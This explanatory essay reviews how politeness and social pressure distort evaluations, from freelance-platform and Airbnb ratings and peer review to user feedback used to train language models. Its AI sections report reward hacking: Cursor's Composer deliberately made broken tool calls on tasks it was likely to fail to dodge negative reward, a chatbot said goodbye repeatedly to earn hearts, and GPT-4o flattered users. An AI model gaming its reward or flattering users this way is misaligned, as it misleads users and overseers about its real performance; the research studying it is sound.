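Users often gave a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and with the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness, but their results show a trade-off.

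The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave them. But hearts mostly reflected tone, and users gave them to only about one message in a thousand.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings to confirm it.

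Missing feedback can hide failures as effectively as polite feedback does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A system that learned from eBay feedback but ignored sales with no feedback would similarly miss problems in those sales.

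Training on polite thanks for a failed attempt can quickly ruin a model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model shop online for simulated users and retrained it each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. A second model inferred approval from the users' reactions. In three of five runs, the second model misclassified one to three polite farewells as approval on the first night. One user had written "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without a purchase. The shopping model's score in these runs then fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100, mostly because it stopped buying anything, and never recovered.

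Kongsilp then made the second model check whether the user had given a clear verdict before it counted a reaction as approval. Four of the next five runs avoided the collapse and scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60, however, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why. The stricter test had left the shopping model with only about two attempts a day to learn from.

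In another experiment, the simulated customers couldn't see whether an agent had changed their booking or order. In 80% of the attempts that the agent learned from, it had failed and the customer had thanked it. These customers' private judgment was favourable but wrong, so correcting for politeness would not have helped.

Kongsilp used very small models and set how politely the simulated shoppers behaved, so the results show how a collapse can happen but not how often it would happen with real users.

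### Where current training uses written feedback

Tone is not the main source of reward in current training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning for language models, based on human feedback, checkable results and rubrics (lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response). Human feedback includes comparisons and the reactions of ordinary users, and politeness can affect each differently.

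| Source of reward | Typical use | How politeness could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | Mathematics and code | It can't, since a program checks the answer |
| Rubrics | Open-ended tasks with clear criteria | The model that applies the criteria may be lenient |
| Comparisons | General helpfulness | People may be kinder about one response than the other |
| Users' reactions and messages | Improving a product already in use | People may thank the system for a failure or not mention it |

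*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps that training can exploit. But the book acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which using checkable rewards for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

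Some written feedback in training comes from software. *More Than a Score* (2026) reviews methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards, so that a model can learn from its corrected answers as well as its first attempts. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later version of Composer received written hints during training, such as a list of better tools after it called the wrong one. Such a hint identifies a specific mistake, so its tone hardly matters.

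Other methods learn from what users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents one that uses people's past conversations and the feedback they give in their own words. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents one that doesn't turn comments into numbers. The model learns which responses tend to receive which comments, and a user can then request the kind of response that receives praise. If people had also praised failed responses, the model would produce some failures when asked for praised responses.

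*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how likely a model is to write each word of its reply before and after reading the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only," the model is less likely to write the extra words after reading that message, and training then discourages them. After training on 14,000 conversations, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%.

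This method should cope well with softened criticism, because it uses what a complaint is about as well as how harsh it sounds. It is less suited to omitted criticism, as when a user gives up and changes the subject without complaining. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the model often treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly positive.

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots, Peng and colleagues found that about 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Because praise is so rare in this kind of data, unfair criticism may be a bigger danger than misread praise. For example, some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, which amounts to a negative p in the regression.

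Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints, a tiny number compared with the 186,000 examples in their final data. The correction raised the reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal of a sensitive request from 29% to 90%. However, it lowered the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97% to 72%.

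## Are people polite to machines, and can language models decode politeness?

The customers whose polite thanks misled Kongsilp's shopping model were simulated. Real people may not bother to be polite to a machine, since it has no feelings to hurt.

### Rating a computer to its face

Nass and colleagues first reported the best-known test of whether people are polite to computers in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney described it fully in 1999. Stanford University students used a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, tested the students on them, marked their answers and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room. If people treat a computer like a teacher who asks "How did I do?", they should give higher ratings on the computer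 that taught them. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

Each group in the original experiment had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original difference between groups was about 1.6 standard deviations. The new one was practically zero, with a plausible range of about −0.4 to 0.3, which is consistent with slight politeness but not with an effect close to the original size.

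Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s and no longer is. Heyselaar also acknowledges that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both. If so, both averages should be close to what the Stanford students gave the computer that asked about itself, and they are. But this is weak evidence, because it compares students in different countries almost 30 years apart.

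Experiments with other devices have had mixed results, and people generally make less effort for machines than for other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

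Chatbots might be different. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat them socially, because they are new and behave more like people than a desktop computer does. If novelty is the reason, the effect should fade as chatbots become familiar.

### What chatbot users praise and correct

Records of real conversations show how often users say anything kind. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Leaving out the message that opens each conversation, the shares come to:

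| Follow-up message | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 55% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 36% |
| The same request repeated, with no feedback | 7% |
| Praise | 2% |

Researchers disagree about how common criticism is, mainly because they define it differently. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for explicit signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in WildChat and found dissatisfaction in 9% of conversations with more than one turn and satisfaction in 4%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi also counted requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" By that standard, 30 of the 34 WildChat users whose conversations they labelled by hand gave feedback in their second message. Some of those users may simply have thought of something else they wanted.

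People also correct agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of agent sessions with several turns. This figure is approximate because it relies on a list of words to identify corrections.

These users rarely give praise, so they rarely hide criticism behind it. Their silence is a bigger problem, and it does not seem to come mainly from tact. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one person said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard", and several others agreed. So a user who moves on to a new request may be satisfied or may have given up.

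The little praise that users give models can mislead for reasons other than politeness. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. These users probably meant their praise, so correcting for politeness would not help.

When people don't say what they think of an answer, researchers can record their behavior instead. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers. Adding these signals to a reward model that used only text raised its accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. Politeness is unlikely to affect how people move a mouse, but a long look at a paragraph can mean either interest or confusion.

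### Whether the feedback improves a model

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make good training material. They took responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two sets of replacements, one with access to the complaint and one from the original request alone. They then trained two small models on each set. Including the complaint improved scores on short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, more complex tasks in all four. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

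Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback works and that the usual way of measuring it is flawed. They planted errors in good responses and asked two models to improve the responses, with and without simulated feedback. They repeated the comparison with real responses and real complaints. A language model then checked whether each new version had fixed the problem. In a separate test, a model chose the better of the two versions without seeing the feedback.

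| Responses | Model making the improvements | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version when only feedback led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The 34% in the last column looks low, but it is not necessarily worse than guessing, because the judge could also declare a tie. The results for real complaints are also less reliable than they appear, because the checking model's verdicts on them agreed only weakly with a person's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

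Don-Yehiya and colleagues show convincingly that a complaint helps fix the response it is about, which is different from improving a model in general. Liu and colleagues tested their trained models on new questions that nobody had complained about, so a judge that overlooks specific corrections can explain only part of their disappointing results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half the real feedback because it expressed one user's preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe.

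### Models as polite writers

Language models also write feedback, and researchers can study their politeness the same way they study people's. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues gave models Yoon and colleagues' scenarios about Bob and Ann (*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, 2025). They told each model how many stars out of five a speaker privately thought a cake or poem deserved, and had it choose one of the eight remarks, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". They also asked which remarks were literally true of which ratings, to set up the literal listener.

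They then estimated the values that best explained each model's choices. These include the weight on each of the speaker's three goals, as well as φ, the mix of motives the speaker wants to convey, which ranges from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

Instructions changed the models' choices in the expected direction, but by more than they change people's. People's φ was 0.49 when their goal was to be informative and 0.37 when it was to be kind, while the models' φ differed much more between the two goals. When told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, the models put little weight on either informing or actually pleasing the listener, and a lot on seeming kind. Murthy and colleagues call this a signature of sycophancy, but the instruction asked for something close to flattery, so the result does not show that the models flatter people unprompted.

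Models that reasoned before answering aimed to seem more informative. Their φ was higher by 0.23 with a small amount of reasoning and by 0.21 with a medium amount. But for Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so other differences between them could explain some of the increase.

In separate tests, Murthy and colleagues tracked two open models as they were trained on two sets of feedback, using two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. Readers of AI-written feedback therefore can't assume that all models are polite in the same way.

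Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared models with people. When choosing among the eight remarks, GPT-4o came closest to people's choices, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below 0.2 for the smallest models. Even the best models tended to pick the same remark every time, whereas people varied.

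Zhao and Hawkins then let three models write freely and compared their remarks with those of the 156 people described earlier. New participants preferred the model's remark 66% of the time. But the models hedged and were indirect even about good work, which people mostly just praised. A reader used to human feedback could mistake that hedged praise for tactful criticism.

### Models as readers of politeness

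In both studies, the model was given the private rating and had to find suitable words. Readers have the harder task of inferring the rating from the words, because the same words can fit several ratings.

In a test reported in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a language model sorted 135 of the remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's data by type of politeness. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 hints. The original labels took the speaker's private rating into account, so "It was interesting" counted as a hint if the speaker had given the performance 0 out of 3. The model didn't have the rating, and a person who saw only the remark might have done no better.

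Kongsilp's results are less flattering, because the text should have contained the clues. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote 6,506 user reactions of specified kinds and then classified them. It recognised every firm rejection, but mistook half of the polite complaints and half of the sarcastic remarks for approval. Some of these reactions may not have conveyed what the model was meant to write, so the errors may come from poor writing, poor reading or both.

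Longer texts are easier for models to decode. In the research by Teo and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4.1's predictions from the text of peer reviews correlated at about 0.7 with the reviewers' scores. But those scores are part of the evaluation too, and may be kinder than what the reviewers privately thought. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but no model can recover a rating from words that fit several ratings.

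### Calibrating a reader

Researchers could improve a reader model by training it on cases that pair a text with a candid judgment, such as the freelance platform's public comments and its confidential question about rehiring. The model would learn to estimate from a comment how likely the client was to be dissatisfied. If it is calibrated, about 30% of the clients to whom it gives a 30% chance of being dissatisfied will have been dissatisfied. Researchers should check this on clients whose comments were not in the training data.

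The calculation behind such a reader is Bayes' rule:

chance of a judgment, given the text ∝ how often people with that judgment write the text × how common the judgment is

Either factor can change after training. Suppose half the clients in the training data were dissatisfied, and "solid work" appeared in 40% of their comments and 80% of satisfied clients' comments. A year later, nobody has collected new confidential answers, and the phrase has become more common. The table gives two possible reasons for the increase.

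| | Dissatisfied clients | Dissatisfied clients who write "solid work" | All clients who write it | Chance that a client who writes it is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Later, if the work has improved | 20% | 40% | 72% | 11% |
| Later, if clients have become kinder | 50% | 64% | 72% | 44% |

The phrase is equally common in the last two rows, so counting it can't show which row is correct. The old estimate of 33% is too high for one row and too low for the other. Only new candid judgments can tell them apart, so anyone using a reader model needs to keep collecting some.

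Switching to a different group of writers causes the same problem, even if nobody's habits change. A model trained on reviews by one company's managers may misread reviews from another's, just as a hospital can misread "excellent" from an unfamiliar medical school. Writers may also adapt to the reader. Once clients learn that freelancers lose jobs over reviews that say "solid work", those who want to be kind will write "superb" instead.

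Kongsilp set one version of the model that read users' reactions to mistake no more than 3% of rejections for approval. To measure how much a change of task can matter, Kongsilp retrained this version nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and then testing it on that type. This error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering. With the simulated shoppers, whose reactions were unlike most of its training data, this version mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and farewells for success.

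The stricter version, which first checked for a clear verdict, cut that to 1.0%, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%. The improvement is partly because Kongsilp had already seen the failures and put a nearly identical farewell in the labelling instructions. The 3% target was also based on Qwen3-32B's labels rather than what users privately thought, so the reader could meet it and still make the same mistakes as that model.

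A reader model should also report its uncertainty. Peng and colleagues' reward model estimates the probability of each of four satisfaction levels, then averages the levels, weighted by probability, into one score. A reaction that is equally likely to mean 1 or 4 therefore gets 2.5, the same as one that is clearly lukewarm. Kongsilp's reader avoids this by giving no score when a reaction is unclear.

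### When a model writes the evaluation

An evaluator can also have a language model write the text. A client might type "fine, but the second half is a muddle, make it nice" and post the result. The tone then depends on the client's judgment, the instruction and the model's default style. Since instructions affect models' politeness more than people's, two clients who think equally well of a report could post very different comments.

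That does not have to make the text less informative. Zhao and Hawkins showed participants a speaker's private rating and two remarks, one written for that rating and one for a different rating. Participants chose the matching remark about 76% of the time when a model had written both, and 71% when people had. The models' remarks reflected the ratings at least as clearly as people's did, but the models had been given the rating. If a referee asks a model to review a paper without giving it the referee's own opinion, the text contains the model's assessment, which the referee may not share.

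These remarks were only about a sentence long, so they can't show whether AI-assisted peer reviews are kinder or give higher scores than other reviews. That would require comparing assisted and unassisted reviews of the same papers. Even then, a difference in tone alone would not show whether the referees had become more generous or had only changed their wording.

AI-written text also weakens some of the clues that experienced readers use. Physicians trusted detailed comments on residents more than general ones, but a language model can produce a page of plausible detail from one line of notes. A model calibrated to interpret human comments would also be less reliable on AI-written ones, since a hedge that once suggested reservations may now only reflect the writing model's usual phrasing.

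## Are evaluators more candid when fewer people see the answer?

Whoever collects evaluations can change who sees them instead of trying to decode polite comments. People call several different arrangements "private" or "anonymous", and each removes different reasons for being kind. The table shows what might still hold back a client who disliked a freelancer's report under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Example | What the client might still worry about |
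|---|---|---|
| Hide the evaluator's name | The freelancer sees only the average of five clients' scores | Costing the freelancer work |
| Hide the answer from the person evaluated | The client tells only the platform | Costing the freelancer work, if the platform acts on the answer |
| Hide the answer from the public | The client sends the freelancer a private message | Hurting the freelancer's feelings, or getting an angry reply |
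| Promise that the answer will have no consequences | The platform says that an extra question will not affect the freelancer's score | Hurting the freelancer's feelings, if the freelancer reads the answer |

The evidence that evaluators become more candid is strongest for hiding the answer from the person evaluated, and much weaker for hiding only the evaluator's name. Most real systems combine several of these arrangements, so it is hard to tell which one made people more candid.

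### Answers that the person evaluated never sees

In the cleanest test, an essay experiment by Benoît and colleagues, evaluators' comments were about one grade kinder when the essay's writer would read them. The evaluators and writers were strangers, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the difference.

The freelance platform that Filippas and colleagues studied introduced a confidential question about rehiring. It told employers that it would use their answers only for internal evaluation and would not share them with workers or other employers. About 15% of employers gave a negative answer, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public.

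The 4% seems to cover all public ratings, including those from employers who skipped the private question. Among employers who answered it, the breakdown of public scores by private answer implies that about 6% gave three stars or fewer. The clearest sign that employers are kinder in public is still that 28.4% of those who privately answered "definitely not" publicly gave four stars or more.

Comparing public and private ratings also leaves out employers who gave no public rating. In the 2017 version of their paper, Filippas and colleagues report that employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to leave no public feedback.

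Airbnb, the home-rental site, has similarly asked guests whether they would recommend a listing, and never displayed their answers. An early draft of *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) found that only 6% of guests who would not recommend a listing gave it five stars in public. On the freelance platform, about 26% of employers who would probably or definitely not rehire someone publicly gave that person more than 4.75 stars.

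Airbnb's guests were not necessarily more candid than the employers. Only about 3% of guests said they would not recommend the listing, compared with the 15% of employers who gave a negative answer. Guests could answer only yes or no, so many lukewarm ones probably said yes. Those who said no would then have had worse experiences and been less tempted to give five stars.

The draft also compares guests who rented a private room with guests of the same host who rented the entire home. Among guests who would not recommend the listing, those in a private room were more likely to give four or five stars anyway. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that these guests had got to know the host and felt empathy or an obligation. Some guests who never posted a review gave similar reasons in Airbnb's surveys, such as that the host had made them feel welcome.

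### What happened when private answers began to count

By March 2015, the freelance platform had changed its private question to "How likely are you to recommend this freelancer to a friend or colleague?", with answers from 0 to 10. It then announced that it would use the answers to calculate a new score for each worker's public profile. To protect employers, it updated the score only after a worker had received five new answers. A worker could identify an employer's answer only if all five employers in a batch had answered 0 or all five had answered 10.

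This change helps separate two reasons employers might rate kindly. Employers who feared only an angry response from the worker had little reason to change their answers, because the platform still hid who had given which score. But those who felt bad about hurting a worker's chances of future jobs, as in the model of rating inflation described earlier, now had a reason to be more generous.

Private ratings began to rise immediately. Employers might have become happier, for instance because the new scores helped them choose better workers. To check, Filippas and colleagues again predicted ratings from employers' written comments, using a program trained on data from before the change. The predicted and actual ratings were close before the change, but afterwards the actual ratings rose while the predictions changed little.

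On average, the gap between actual and predicted ratings widened by 0.13 points, or about 8% of its standard deviation. Filippas and colleagues prefer an analysis that compares each employer's ratings before and after the change and leaves out employers and workers with 25 or more contracts. In that analysis, the gap widened by 0.07 points immediately and then by another 0.011 points a month, which would add up to about 0.23 points after 15 months.

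These changes are small on a scale from 0 to 10, but private ratings already averaged more than 9 before the platform published them, so they had little room to rise. The high average also means few employers were using their privacy to give very low ratings.

The change affected the whole platform at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose answers stayed private. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers began telling employers how much the private score mattered. That could have made employers feel pressured or realise how much harm a low score could do. In a survey mentioned in the 2017 version, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Some employers may also have doubted that a batch of five would hide them.

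The evidence therefore suggests that both concern for the worker and fear of retaliation affected ratings, but not how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether employers were reacting to the worker seeing the score, other employers seeing it, or the jobs at stake, because all three changed together. Employers gave higher ratings than before even though their names were hidden.

### Simultaneous disclosure on Airbnb

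Simultaneous disclosure hides each side's review until both have posted or the deadline has passed. It stops a host from answering a bad review with another bad review, but the guest's name and opinion still become public. It should therefore reduce guests' fear of retaliation but not their concern for the host.

Airbnb tested this in a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. Some hosts and guests could see the other side's review as soon as it appeared, and others had to wait. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, give these results:

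| | Reviews visible immediately | Simultaneous disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Guests' reviews with five stars overall | 74% | 73% |
| Guests' reviews with negative text | 13% | 14% |
| Hosts' reviews with negative text | 3% | 3% |

*Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes the same experiment in terms that make the effect sound larger, reporting that simultaneous disclosure increased the rate of negative text by 12% for guests and 17% for hosts. These are relative increases from low starting points, and they seem to include the effect of people writing more reviews. Hosts wrote about 10% more reviews, which would account for over half of their 17% increase.

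People may have posted more because they were curious to see what the other side had written. The extra reviewers may have had worse experiences than people who would have posted anyway, so the extra criticism may not all reflect greater candour.

Simultaneous disclosure also reduced one-star ratings from guests by 31%, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to less retaliation against hosts who had criticised them. Because reducing retaliatory one-star ratings raises the average while reducing polite five-star ratings lowers it, the change in average ratings understates how much honesty improved.

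Even so, the effect was small. The 2015 draft estimated that five-star ratings fell by about 1.5 percentage points, and contrasted this with a 7.7-point fall in an earlier laboratory experiment. Under simultaneous disclosure, some guests still rated a listing more kindly in public than in their hidden recommendation. According to the Airbnb paper's abstract, the change in feedback also did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor-quality hosts or guests stay in the market because others can't identify them. Fear of a bad review in return therefore explains little of Airbnb's high ratings. The freelance platform also disclosed reviews simultaneously, and its ratings still rose.

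### Appraisals with and without consequences

Managers also rate employees more generously when the rating will affect the employee. Jawahar and Williams (1997) combined 22 studies in *Where All the Children Are Above Average* and found that ratings for administrative decisions, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

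This is good evidence that a rating's purpose matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of consequences. Employees usually read their developmental appraisals, while researchers normally keep research ratings confidential. Grouping the two together therefore mixes the effect of removing consequences with the effect of hiding the answer. Padgett's comparison of managers' official and research-only ratings has the same problem, because the research ratings were both confidential and free of consequences.

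If every rating drops by the same amount, the ranking of employees stays the same, so lower ratings are not necessarily more informative. Removing the consequences of ratings helps most when managers had been inflating some employees' ratings more than others'.

Nor does lowering the stakes necessarily make the wording blunter, as the constant hedging on Toronto's informal coaching forms showed.

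### Anonymous and published peer review

Peer review is useful for studying the effects of naming reviewers and publishing their reports. It can't show what happens when the person evaluated never sees the answer, because authors always read the reports on their papers.

In *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity*, Sahakyan and AlShebli (2025) analysed more than 80,000 first-round reviews of papers in *Nature Communications* and *PLOS One*. Reviewers could choose whether to sign, and about one in five did. The language model GPT-4o sorted the sentences into four tones. Signed reviews were significantly more appreciative, more constructive and more questioning than anonymous ones. They were also slightly less critical, but that difference was not significant.

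On this evidence, reviewers who sign their reviews give more praise and suggestions but not much less criticism. However, those who sign may have liked the paper more to begin with, so the results can't show how the same reviewer would write with and without a name. The sample also includes only accepted papers, so it leaves out reviews of rejected papers, where a named reviewer would have had most to fear.

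Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when five journals began publishing reviewers' reports. Reviewers could stay anonymous, and only 8.1% agreed to be named. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that the study found no change in the balance of positive and negative language, and that reviewers who wrote positive reviews were more willing to be named. The second finding is a good reason to suspect that the signed reviews in Sahakyan and AlShebli's data are friendlier partly because reviewers who write friendly reviews are more likely to sign them.

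Only 35.8% of the people invited to review agreed to do so, according to the same summary. Without a comparison, that figure doesn't show that publication put the others off. Bravo and colleagues concluded that publishing reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review.

A randomised trial at UAI 2022, an artificial intelligence conference, hid some reviewers' names from the other reviewers during discussions of the papers, so reviewers didn't choose for themselves whether to be anonymous. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), a language model gave the anonymous posts an average politeness score of 3.73 out of 5 and the named posts 3.71. Hiding names from colleagues made practically no difference to politeness. But these reviewers were discussing somebody else's paper with each other, so the trial can't show whether they would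 be blunter to an author who didn't know their names.

Anonymity can change what people write about without making them less polite. In *Sorry, I don’t good English*, Kim (2023) had 19 Japanese university students comment on one another's English essays, once anonymously and once in face-to-face groups.

| | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Comments of praise | 39 | 29 |
| Criticisms and suggestions | 62 | 137 |
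| Share of criticisms and suggestions that were blunt | 5% | 5% |

Kim concluded that the results did not fully support the idea that anonymity makes criticism easier. The students softened nearly all their criticism in both settings, and they often put "I think" in front of praise as well, which suggests they hedged more from habit than from fear. But criticisms and suggestions rose from 61% of comments to 82% when the students were anonymous.

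The students could talk to each other in the face-to-face groups, so they may have made some criticisms aloud. When they were anonymous, they had to write everything down, including questions about what a sentence meant. This difference could explain much of the increase, and 19 students are too few to show how Japanese students in general behave. The experiment is better evidence that students can still word their comments politely when anonymous than that anonymity leads to more criticism.

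### What candour costs

Hiding evaluators' names makes it harder to hold them responsible for abuse or carelessness. Sahakyan and AlShebli cite surveys in which researchers reported inappropriate comments about authors' gender, race or nationality. Such comments may be rare, as they were in the anonymous Australian student surveys described earlier, but a single comment can do a lot of harm to someone at the start of a career.

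Signing reviews might also make reviewers fairer. In Sahakyan and AlShebli's main analysis, anonymous reviewers used more appreciative language with some groups of authors than with others, but these differences were not significant in signed reviews. However, the sample had almost four times as many anonymous reviews as signed ones, so a difference of the same size would be harder to detect in the signed reviews. Authors outside the top-ranked institutions received more critical reviews whether or not the reviewer signed.

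Some people would rather not review if they have to sign their names. A literature review in *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing* (2019) found some evidence that open review deters reviewers, and little sign that it changes the quality of reviews. Early-career researchers have more to lose by signing criticism of senior researchers than senior researchers have by signing criticism of them, so requiring names may silence early-career reviewers more.

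Hiding the answer from the person evaluated also prevents them from learning from it. If clients say privately that they wouldn't rehire a freelancer, the freelancer may lose work without finding out that their reports are badly organised. The freelancer also can't correct mistakes in the answer, such as a client blaming them for somebody else's delay.

Private answers are most candid when nobody uses them, which is a further problem for platforms. Holtz and Fradkin suggest that platforms rely more on private feedback because it is less prone to inflation. But when the freelance platform put private scores on workers' profiles in March 2015, employers began to inflate those too. A platform could use the answers less visibly, for example to decide which freelancers to recommend, but employers who found out might still inflate them. The platform would also have broken its word if it had promised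 employers that their answers would have no consequences.

One compromise is to ask evaluators for both a short confidential judgment for whoever makes the decision and comments that help the person improve. Journals already do this when they let reviewers write separately to the editor and the authors. It works badly if the authors never hear the decisive objection because it is only in the confidential note, as happened to some authors at *Perspectives on Medical Education*. An editor can pass the objection on without naming the reviewer, but reviewers who expect that may soften what they tell the editor.

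## Do better scales, rankings or payments draw out franker judgments?

A platform can also keep the same audience and change the question. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari describe a trial of this on a large website for hiring freelancers. For 90 days, the site added a question to its feedback form and showed each client one of six versions at random. 66,755 clients submitted feedback.

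One version used a numerical scale, and others used verbal scales with more grades of praise than of criticism. On the verbal scales, clients might choose an adjective, from "terrible" or "mediocre" up to "phenomenal" and "best possible!", or say how the freelancer compared with their expectations. The maximum accounted for 80.6% of ratings on the numerical scale, but no more than 35.8% on any verbal scale.

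The verbal scales make it much easier to tell freelancers apart. If a buyer looks at one numerical rating for each of two randomly chosen freelancers, both ratings will be the maximum about 65% of the time (0.806 squared). On the verbal scales, that would happen at most 13% of the time.

Garg and Johari conclude that the verbal ratings were lower and revealed much more about freelancers' quality. The gain seems to be mainly at the top of the scale, where the new wording got clients to separate good work from excellent work. It did less to bring out harsh opinions. According to Stanford Engineering's *This story is rated five stars!*, very few of the verbal ratings were at the bottom, much as with one-star ratings.

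### Why the truth became easier to tell

Stanford Engineering quotes Garg as explaining that "people don't like to give negative reviews, but they also don't want to lie". Five stars has no fixed meaning. Some clients take it to mean that nothing went wrong, so they can give it to an average freelancer without feeling dishonest, but calling the same person "the best freelancer I ever hired" would be a plain falsehood. Alempaki, Burdea and Read's game also suggests that this distinction matters, since players were less willing to tell a direct lie than to mislead in other ways.

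The verbal scales also make an honest rating less unkind, because they offer several grades of praise. A client can choose a middling answer that still sounds friendly, whereas four stars out of five looks like a complaint.

One version of the question included a promise that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score, and this made only a small difference. Perhaps the wording of the scale mattered more than the consequences. But clients may have assumed that an extra question didn't count anyway, in which case the promise added nothing. The trial therefore can't show how they would answer if the verbal ratings decided who got work. On the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, confidential ratings began to rise as soon as they counted.

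Verbal scales can inflate too. Stanford Engineering reports that average verbal ratings barely changed overall but rose slowly during the trial among clients who rated often. Ninety days is too short to know how far they would rise. Superlatives can become routine, as "A+++" did on eBay, and a client who often sees "phenomenal" may stop thinking of it as a lie.

### What each method can recover

A form that allows only certain answers loses information even when the evaluator is perfectly candid. Suppose a manager has two groups of three reports, privately marks each report out of 10, and considers any mark below 5 unacceptable.

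| What the form asks for | Strong group (9, 8, 7) | Weak group (4, 3, 2) | What a reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Up, up, up | Down, down, down | The order within each group |
| A description of use | Usable as it is, usable as it is, needs small changes | All need rewriting | Differences between reports that fit the same description |
| A ranking | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Whether any report is good enough, and the size of the gaps |
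| Exactly one "high" rating | High, not high, not high | High, not high, not high | Which group is stronger |
| At most one "high" rating | High, not high, not high | None high | Whether a report without the rating is a 2 or an 8 |

No row is best for every purpose. An employer choosing one report from a group needs only the ranking, but an employer deciding whether to pay for any of them needs to know whether they are good enough.

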